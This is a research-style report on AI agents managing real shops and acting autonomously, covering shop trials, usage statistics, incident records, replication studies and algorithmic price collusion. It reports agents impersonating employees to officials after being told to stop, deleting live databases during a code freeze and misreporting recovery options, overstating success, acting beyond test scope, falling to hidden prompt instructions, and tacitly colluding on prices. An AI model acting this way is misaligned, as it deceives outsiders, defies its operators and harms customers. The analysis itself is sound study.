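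Mona's dealings with officials were more serious. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it later used another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Telling it to stop evidently wasn't enough. The company could instead have made the email system reject any message signed with an employee's name.

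One barista was happy with his pay but not with his boss, Mona. He told AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). Whether this amounts to harm is open to dispute. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) contradicts itself, reporting no direct harm so far in its summary but referring to violations of labour rights in its explanation.

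### Did any of them make money?

The vending machines have the best record, with few loss-making weeks by late 2025. Selling snacks from a fridge is a narrow job with quick feedback, which probably helped.

The larger shops struggled. By September, Andon Market had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the $40,000 drop presumably came from fitting out the shop, so it doesn't measure trading losses. The low revenue is a clearer sign of trouble, because it left nothing for rent, stock or wages.

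Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the Stockholm café had taken in more than $5,700 about three weeks after opening, but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. PYMNTS's headline about booming business seems overstated. The café drew 50 to 80 curious visitors a day, many of whom may have come for the novelty.

Newer models didn't do better at starting businesses from nothing. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three current models each start five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, and run them for 77 hours without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules, which included easy refunds and a ban on contacting strangers to sell to them. All 15 businesses lost money. The totals below come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

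| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little, but an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. The trial also lasted only 77 hours, and most people who start a business would show a loss after that long. Andon Labs had no human founders in the trial for comparison.

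An agent that takes over a running business has an easier start but can still do badly. In July, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* described an agent that had 24 hours to grow an existing phone app "as much as possible, now". The agent gained five users, earned nothing and, according to its operators, lied and sent spam. They put the loss at $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss must come from other costs.

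The start-up Skyfall AI has reported more encouraging results for Steve-001, a system that runs three businesses the company bought. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one of them rose by 127.7%, while revenue at another was still 3% below its level at purchase. However, a business can raise revenue through advertising or low prices without raising profit, and Skyfall had an incentive to report good results because it was launching a product.

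### The work people kept

People still did essential work in all three of the main trials, though reports about "AI-run" shops can give the impression that nobody else was involved. Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026).

| | Project Vend, phase two | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | People made the purchases | Luna had a card and a fixed budget | Mona ordered stock; a barista says it asked him to cover some purchases |
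| Legal responsibility for staff | The agent had no authority to hire | Andon Labs employed the staff and guaranteed their pay | Andon Labs employed the staff and would have intervened over low pay |
| Physical work | Delivering goods and filling shelves | Serving visitors and restocking | Making and serving coffee |
| Rescue | Stopped the onion contract; removed the false chief executive | Reminded Luna of its rules; reviewed the dismissal | Caught unusable orders; told Mona to stop impersonating colleagues |

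Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. According to *On Running a Real Business*, Luna's post on the Andon Market website, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when it gets stuck. SFGate's reporter thought people still had to rubber-stamp everything. Luna has made false statements about the shop before, so its account is weak evidence. Someone had asked for logs that separate human decisions from the AI's, which would be much better evidence than the post.

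A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna, the AI manager, sends him to the back room, he sometimes stays put to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. The shop's results depend partly on his judgement, because the bad instructions he ignores do no harm.

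### What the simulator leaves out

A simulated shop contains only the events that its designers thought of or that a model invents. Nobody would probably have written a test about onion futures, exploding eggs or a coaster that is really an electrical cover. Anthropic gives this variety of unexpected situations as one reason for running Project Vend. Real shops also have perishable stock, employment law and staff who can object.

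The trials also give evidence that agents deceive people outside games. Luna's silence towards job candidates and Mona's use of borrowed names misled real people, including licensing officials, for the sake of the business, although the models may have suspected an experiment. The trials could not test whether agents would form cartels as they did in the simulations, because an agent that runs the only AI shop in the street has no other agents to collude with.

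Real consequences also make such trials harder to justify. Willison objects that they take up the time of outsiders who never agreed to take part. Andon Labs can promise its baristas a salary regardless of what Mona does, but it can't return the time a licensing official loses.

### Why a few shops can't give a failure rate

The incidents with the eggs and the candles don't show how often AI managers fail. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many decisions the agents made and how many went wrong. If Luna makes 30 decisions a day, it made about 4,500 in its first five months. Twenty known blunders would then be an error rate of about 0.4%, or about 4% if only one blunder in ten became public, and the published reports are consistent with both rates.

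Accounts of these trials also favor the most interesting errors. Andon Labs set up the café to expose how AI fails, and journalists would rather report an exploding egg than a correct milk order. The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees tried to trick the agent for fun, and the seven vending machines in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) all stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. In other cases the record understates the harm because people stepped in, and nobody knows how much the onion contract or a forgotten attendance policy would eventually have cost.

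Failure could be either more or less common in a large company than in these shops. A large company can give an agent a narrower job, reliable stock data and firm spending limits. But it has more money for fraudsters to target, and it may run hundreds of copies of the same agent. Large companies have had failures too. Starbucks scrapped an AI system for counting stock after nine months, following reports of miscounts, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*.

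A retail chain with 100 branches could get a much better estimate of how an agent compares with human managers by letting the agent order stock for 50 branches chosen at random and leaving the other 50 to their managers. It would have to log every order and every human correction, then compare waste, empty shelves and profit over a full year. The human-run branches are needed because managers also make mistakes, such as ordering too many eggs, and none of the trials so far included a shop run by people with the same budget.

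## Usage records and incident reports from deployed agents

A few experimental shops can't show how much freedom people give AI agents in everyday work. Developers have better records because they run the models that write an agent's instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

Some of the records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Because Anthropic runs this product, it can follow a session from beginning to end. The rest come from thousands of businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. For these, Anthropic can examine only single tool calls, such as editing a file or sending an email, and cannot reliably join them into complete tasks. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading them.

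### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The threshold then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the newcomers may have changed the mix of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

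Time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous. But the increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that regular users had learned to trust the agent with more, which seems reasonable. It also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, but this relies partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate assumes a 50% success rate, which is weak support for letting an agent spend money unsupervised.

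Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving each step and instead watching for problems.

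The Decoder was less impressed and pointed out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

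### The share of actions that people oversee

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by businesses' own agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lowest on very complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to spot, at 67% of calls compared with 87% on the simplest. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

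Although only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, many tasks could include one, because agents take many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that takes 50 actions per task would do something irreversible in about a third of its tasks. If an agent reads 99 web pages and then makes one payment, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, though the payment is what its owner cares about. Neither share shows how often a person approved the irreversible actions.

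These records also cover only one vendor's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where work is unusually easy to check. The sample mixes real work with tests. Anthropic can see an agent order a financial trade, for example, but can't tell whether the trade took place.

### What happens when people approve every step

Newer figures suggest that approval is a weaker safeguard than the February study implied. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A high rate is natural if most requests are harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents.

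Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. The researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that looks for destructive or irreversible commands blocked 89% of the same commands.

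The people caught only six commands that the automatic check had let through, so requiring both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%.

There are two reasons to doubt that the gap is always this large. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them, and Anthropic was about to make the automatic check the default for most paying customers. But even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. For the retailer whose agent makes 10,000 payments a month, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of ordinary errors would be worth 27 cents per payment, enough to pay for about 24 seconds of work.

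A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off. Since August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. The February figures on approval predate this change. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. This resembles the division between strategy and execution that companies say they want. But the analysis excludes agents that run without a conversation, which account for a substantial share of use and presumably have the most autonomy.

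### Independent measurements

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who had agreed to publish their records. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. This broadly confirms Anthropic's finding that most turns are short and a few are very long.

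Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, and took this as a sign that the agent recognises its own uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in the Stanford records, where the agent asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 4.5%. Users also objected to or corrected the result after 46% of their prompts. The Stanford volunteers were early adopters working on public software, so neither set of records establishes how often an agent would ask in a purchasing department, but a company shouldn't count on its agent to ask.

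In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. An agent with a browser may also only look up prices. But the trend covers agents from many developers and suggests that people are connecting agents to tools that can do damage. Tools for financial transactions were still a small group but were growing fast.

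How much autonomy an agent gets also depends on the person in charge of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of programmers, found that the autonomy respondents granted varied much more between programmers than between activities. Without a clear company rule, employees may therefore give agents different amounts of autonomy for the same work.

### Four costly mistakes

Usage records rarely show the harm an agent's actions cause, but incident reports do. The best-known case involves Replit, whose agent builds software for customers. In July 2025, the agent was working for SaaStr, a business network for software founders. The user had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody could change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent had credentials for the live database, and it deleted the data. It then misreported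 what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. SaaStr's founder recovered the data by restoring an earlier version, which the agent had told him was impossible.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether the incident could be explained by the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site, rather than by the agent defying an order. They built two offline copies of the situation, in which an agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze. In the first, the standard tests used to check the fix will wipe and rebuild a table in the live database. In the second, the tests use a temporary database, and everything else is the same.

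Five current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one. Running the tests after a repair is good practice, so an agent can break the freeze without realising it. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs and can't prove that this is what happened, but giving the agent a separate database would have prevented the loss either way.

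A service outage at Amazon led to a dispute about whether AI was to blame. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the British accountancy body, relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business let the company's coding agent, Kiro, try to resolve a technical problem on its own. The agent's intervention caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for examining cloud costs. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a wrong set of access rights) and that the same thing could have happened with any software tool or a manual change.

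Amazon's reply is probably right about the access rights, but it doesn't clear the agent, which chose how to use them. An engineer with the same rights might have chosen a safer repair or asked a colleague first.

An agent called Cursor was handling system support tasks at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when it deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The founder was watching but could not stop it. The incident shows a limit of the supervision that Anthropic sees among experienced users, who can interrupt a long programming session but cannot react in time to stop a deletion this fast.

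When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent swore, quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. The confession made the story famous, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question that assumed guilt. Moreover, the rule it quoted was about commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, which isn't normally used to delete databases.

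In the largest reported payment error in this group, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet transferred about $441,000. Wang and colleagues list the likely hazard as a token amount in the wrong unit. The error was possible because the agent was allowed to send that much at once. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so the owner depends on the recipient to return the money. In offline copies of this incident, the five current models didn't repeat the error, although an older one did. A limit on the size of each transfer would protect the owner whichever model the agent uses.

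### Agents that acted outside their tests

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted on outside computer systems. These disclosures are important evidence of what agents can do, but the test conditions were unlike those in an ordinary office.

Evaluators set very difficult tasks, sometimes impossible ones, to find the limits of a model's abilities. They may run thousands of copies at once and score them only on success, which rewards any method that reaches the goal. A company's agent usually has a task it can finish by ordinary means, and its makers have added safeguards meant for customers.

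Wang and colleagues collected 199 incidents, 30 of which occurred in developers' evaluations. They attribute 21 of those 30, but only six of the other 169, to agents that went beyond the scope of their task.

However, an office can be more dangerous than a test because the agent already has real passwords, customer records and perhaps a company card, and can cause a loss without breaking into anything. Ordinary tasks can also become impossible, for example when a purchasing agent must get cartons delivered by Friday and every supplier has closed for a holiday. The tests give companies a reason to find out what their agents do when stuck.

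### Four causes

Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could find, and kept 199 incidents suitable for analysis. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use. Most of the others were demonstrations by security researchers. Wang and colleagues use nine labels for the causes, which fit roughly into four groups.

| Cause | Example | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in real use |
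|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Acting on the wrong database, recipient or amount | 33 | At least 23 |
| Excessive permission | Taking a high-impact action that should need a second person's consent | 27 | 21 |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Following an instruction hidden in an email, or using a malicious tool | 104 | 10 involved an attacker |
| Pursuit of the goal past a known limit | Changing live data during a code freeze | 35 | 17 |

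Manipulation is the most common problem in the full collection because security researchers look for it. Of their 89 demonstrations on commercial products, 88 involved an attacker. But 62 of the 72 cases of real harm involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was usually doing its job and missed an ordinary hazard.

A company that spends its whole safety budget on detecting hidden instructions would therefore miss most of the causes of known losses. But it shouldn't ignore attacks, because the record probably understates manipulation. A thief who tricks an agent into paying a false invoice won't publish the method, and the victim may not notice for months.

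The groups also overlap. Replit's agent broke a rule, but it also had credentials it didn't need and may not have known what its commands would delete. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. When they had another model relabel the 72 cases without seeing the original labels, it agreed on the cause in 55.

An agent may also break a rule because the instruction is no longer in its working record. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw assistant to confirm with her before acting on her email. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. The assistant deleted more than 200 emails before she switched off her computer. ICAEW reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". The shopkeeping agent Luna lost its attendance policy in much the same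 way. A clearer instruction wouldn't have helped in either case, but an email program that required the owner's click before deleting anything would have helped Yue.

In all these incidents, the agent had permission to take the action that caused the damage, whatever it misunderstood or ignored. So restricting its permissions is usually the easiest fix, and it works even if nobody has correctly diagnosed the agent's reasoning.

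### Warnings and simulated approvers

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications based on 96 incidents. The five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. When the researchers removed only the suspected cause, the rate fell to 1% or less.

A specific warning worked well. After each tool result, the researchers added a note that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would erase the live database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm fell to 2%. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%, and repeating a general rule also left most of it in place. However, someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and that person should fix the hazard instead, in this example by changing the tests.

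The models did no harm when their actions needed confirmation, but the approver was simulated and approved only what the task had asked for. In Anthropic's experiment, real people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The confirmation result therefore shows what a perfectly attentive approver could achieve, and companies should expect a tired one to prevent much less harm.

Newer models may help too. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models. Anthropic's safety filter blocked its replies in another 30 replications, so it is unknown what the model would have done in those.

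### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

Some reports are wrong. In October 2026, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) covered a disputed claim that an agent had erased a Swedish reality series weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, denied the claim (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). Wang and colleagues found only one other report that was contradicted by its sources, but they had to correct 76 of the 253 reports, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name.

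Even an error-free collection of incidents couldn't give a rate, because nobody counts the tasks that agents complete across all companies. Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6 times as many per month. If agents completed twice as many tasks per month in 2026, the risk per task rose by about 30%, but if they completed ten times as many, it fell by about three quarters. Journalists and researchers may also have become more interested in such incidents, which would raise the number reported.

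*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records and warns readers not to calculate rates from them. It cites NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which carries the same warning on its own reports. Aviation authorities can still calculate accident rates because they also count flights and investigate crashes even if no one volunteers a report. AI agents have no equivalent count or investigations.

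Among the registry's incidents in which a language-model agent acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous systems and 8% of those with assistants. This difference mainly reflects how each kind of incident became public, so it doesn't show that autonomy makes agents nearly seven times as dangerous. Of the 83 incidents with assistants, 76 were weaknesses that researchers had reported or demonstrated, mostly before anyone was hurt, while over half of the incidents with fully autonomous systems came from real attacks or accidents.

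Kumar and colleagues also found that 24% of these incidents involved real harm, but that the share rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Collections also differ in which incidents they include. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists 695 because it covers many kinds of failure between agents and the people who use or encounter them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, three times as many as Wang and colleagues found.

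Many failures never appear on a public list. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents, including 53 from anonymised company reports. Common problems include services that time out and agents that retry the same step forever, which can be expensive but are unlikely to make the news. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines failures that set off no alarm and were discovered hours to months later, so a company may not yet know that an agent wrote a wrong price into a contract last week.

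Surveys don't supply the missing rate either, since they mostly count companies, not tasks. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford says in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that no large, long-term studies have yet compared incident rates under different kinds of security framework.

Complete usage records are more promising because they include the tasks that went well. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of them. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The rates for all sessions are probably far lower, so these figures can't be compared directly with Transluce's.

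A company could estimate its own agents' error rate by checking a random sample of finished tasks. If it examined 500 and found 10 with errors, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 4%. That is precise enough to compare an agent with the staff who used to do the work, but not to detect a fraud that happens once in a million payments. The company would first need a record of everything its agents did. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products in their index offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit.

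## Effects on markets and institutions when many companies delegate

A company that checks a sample of its agents' finished tasks can find wrong payments, but not prices that are too high because its competitors' software has settled on the same level. From the company's point of view, nothing has gone wrong with those prices. Companies have delegated pricing to software for longer than any other business goal, and hotels and airlines have used pricing programs for decades. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that by 2015, more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 popular items on Amazon had automated their prices.

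### How two programs learn to keep prices high

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Calvano and co-authors tested whether simple software could learn to do this by itself. They put two programs in a simulated market, where the programs learned by trial and error using a method called Q-learning.

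Each program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updates one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (this round's profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old (0.15 in the main experiment), and δ sets how much future profit counts (0.95). The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest score. Because of δ, a price cut that earns money now can get a low score if it leads to poor profits later.

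Suppose two carton makers, A and B, use these programs. A carton costs $1 to make, and there are 100 potential customers, some of whom buy nothing when prices are high. The profits below follow from the experiment's demand formula.

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| A level where the programs often settle | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.30 | $32.30 |
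| A cuts its price | $1.60 | $1.78 | $35.50 | $22.50 |
| The next round | About $1.54 | About $1.54 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Highest joint profit | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.80 | $33.80 |

A gains $3.20 in one round by cutting its price, then loses $7.30 in the next. It loses a little more while prices recover, which usually takes five to seven rounds. In the experiment, such cuts reduced the cutter's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and almost never paid off. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had told them to punish price cuts.

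High prices could also arise if the programs failed to learn that a lower price attracts customers. To test this, Calvano and colleagues ran some programs that had no memory of past prices and others that gave little weight to future profit. Both kinds priced close to the competitive level, so the high prices seem to depend on the threat of retaliation. The ordinary programs earned 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. This share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

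The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, though, and few companies would put up with experimental prices for that long.

### Language models need no practice

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in much the same market. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Unlike the agents in the vending-machine simulations, which fixed prices by email, these agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was software. They still reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

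Small changes in wording had a large effect. One version of the instructions told the agent not to undermine profitability, while another mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were too high under both, but under the first, profits came close to the monopoly level. The researchers also copied sentences about avoiding price wars from some agents' notes into others', and the agents that received them charged more. This is good evidence that reasoning about avoiding price wars helps cause the high prices.

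A rerun in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2 gave an average price of $1.79 on the scale of the carton example. The agents captured about 43% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion.

A manager would have trouble finding any of this out by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. It may well refuse to help set up a cartel, but that doesn't show how it will respond to a competitor's price.

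### What happened at German petrol stations

These simulated markets are very simple. No new competitor can enter, and customers can't bargain. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors, crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

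An ambitious manager might both buy software and raise margins, which would make the software's effect on margins look larger than it is. To reduce this bias, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, since head office often supports new technology. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), report an average rise in margins of about 15% in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The rise differed greatly between markets. The table compares the results with those of an earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors.

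| Local stations with the software | Margins in the working paper (two stations) | Margins in the later version (two or three stations) |
|---|---|---|
| Some | No change | No increase |
| All | 28% higher | Almost 40% higher |

A 40% rise would take a station's margin from 10 cents a litre to 14. Margins rose where every local competitor had the software, but not where only one station used it. If the software had simply predicted demand better, they should have risen in both cases. Where every competitor had it, stations also became quicker to respond to a competitor's price cut, but no quicker to follow an increase. This looks a lot like the retaliation in the simulations.

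The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer which stations had the software and could not see which product each used. Harrington (2024) notes that one vendor's software was widespread in Germany. Competitors who share a vendor might end up coordinating through it, even if their programs never learn to retaliate. Plaintiffs in more than 20 American lawsuits from 2022 and 2023 made a similar allegation about RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

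### Warnings from enforcers, and what a ban achieves

Competition law mostly targets agreements, so high prices that arise without one are hard to prosecute. But American officials have warned companies not to rely on ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology.

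A company can test how a language model behaves, even though nobody can fully explain why it chose a particular price. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities try pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and flag software that punishes price cuts. That could catch the pattern in the carton example. But honest shops also match a competitor's lower price, so testers would have to check whether prices climb back afterwards. They would also need to use the company's own instructions, since a few words can change the result.

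Instructions that forbid collusion may not prevent it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors (2026) in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion between language models, but outside enforcement did. By contrast, an explicit ban did reduce coercion in tests of AI managers. This may be because a model can recognise a threat when it writes one, while a price of $1.78 doesn't look like a violation.

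### When competitors use the same model

Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so if competing companies buy the same model, a whole industry might make the same mistakes. Suppose four carton makers are each considering a new factory, and the market has room for only one more. If each decides independently and has a 25% chance of building, all four will build only 0.4% of the time. If all four follow the same model's advice, and the model has a 25% chance of recommending that they build, all four will build 25% of the time. The average number of new factories is one in both cases, but the chance that all four build is 64 times as high when they share a model.

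Lee's experiment measures how similar one model's pricing choices can be. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in 11 combinations. In the first round, when there was no history, sellers using Google's Gemini charged $3.00 and sellers using Anthropic's Claude charged $2.50 in all 220 trials of each model. The prices set by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models varied much more.

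In this market, the competitive price was $1.33 and the most profitable joint price was $2.05, so $3.00 was too high even for sellers setting prices together. When all four sellers used Gemini, they usually lowered their prices from $3.00, but in 4 of 20 runs they kept them there. In those runs, each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under ordinary competition. The agents described this in their notes as stable cooperation. A company with even one competitor using a different model might have learned sooner that its price was too high.

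| Models in the market | Share of the extra profit from perfect collusion |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | None; prices mostly drifted too high |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

Having competitors use different models, the obvious remedy, did not make the markets reliably less collusive overall. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together came closer to the profits of perfect collusion than four Gemini or four Claude sellers did, although the four Gemini sellers charged more on average. The market with one of each model was much less collusive, but after a correction for testing seven mixtures, even that difference could be due to chance.

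Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and gave all sellers the same instructions. Real companies would use different instructions and private data, which should make their choices less alike. The experiment also covers only prices, so it is weak evidence about whether companies would enter the same markets or try to buy the same competitors.

### Why a company might delegate more than it wants to

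Companies can also affect one another simply by deciding to delegate. Suppose two carton makers each earn $10 million a year while managers approve every price and contract. If only one lets its agents act alone, it answers customers in minutes and earns $12 million, while the slower company's earnings fall to $6 million. If both do, neither is faster, the agents make some expensive mistakes, and each company earns $8 million.

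Each company earns more by delegating, whatever its competitor does. But when both delegate, both end up with $2 million less than if they had kept their managers in charge. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises only if requiring managers' approval loses a company more in business than it saves by preventing mistakes, and if the companies can't make a binding agreement to keep requiring it.

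The pressure to delegate should be strongest for small, frequent decisions. A company that takes a day to approve a price change may lose the sale, while a board that spends two weeks debating an acquisition often loses nothing. Share trading, which firms quickly handed to algorithms, fits this pattern. But small decisions can add up to a strategy, so a board could keep its vote on acquisitions and still lose control of how the company competes.

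### A gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people across society could lose influence over the economy bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. In the milder version of this scenario, people stay rich because they own shares or receive government payments, but their labour earns a shrinking proportion of income and AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Output grows, so the usual statistics look healthy even though people have lost the ability to direct resources towards what they care about.

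The argument depends on several premises:

- AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including work that needs judgement.
- Organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
- Institutions serve people largely because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers, and this need fades.
- People don't step in while they still have the power to.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A shortage of computer chips or a political backlash could interrupt progress, but that would help only if people used the time to change how institutions work.

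Customers can also restrain companies by leaving those whose agents treat them badly, and some will pay more to deal with a person. This works when customers can see the problem and have somewhere else to go. Drivers in a town where every petrol station uses pricing software can neither see the problem nor go elsewhere. Customers would also lose influence if AI agents did most of the buying.

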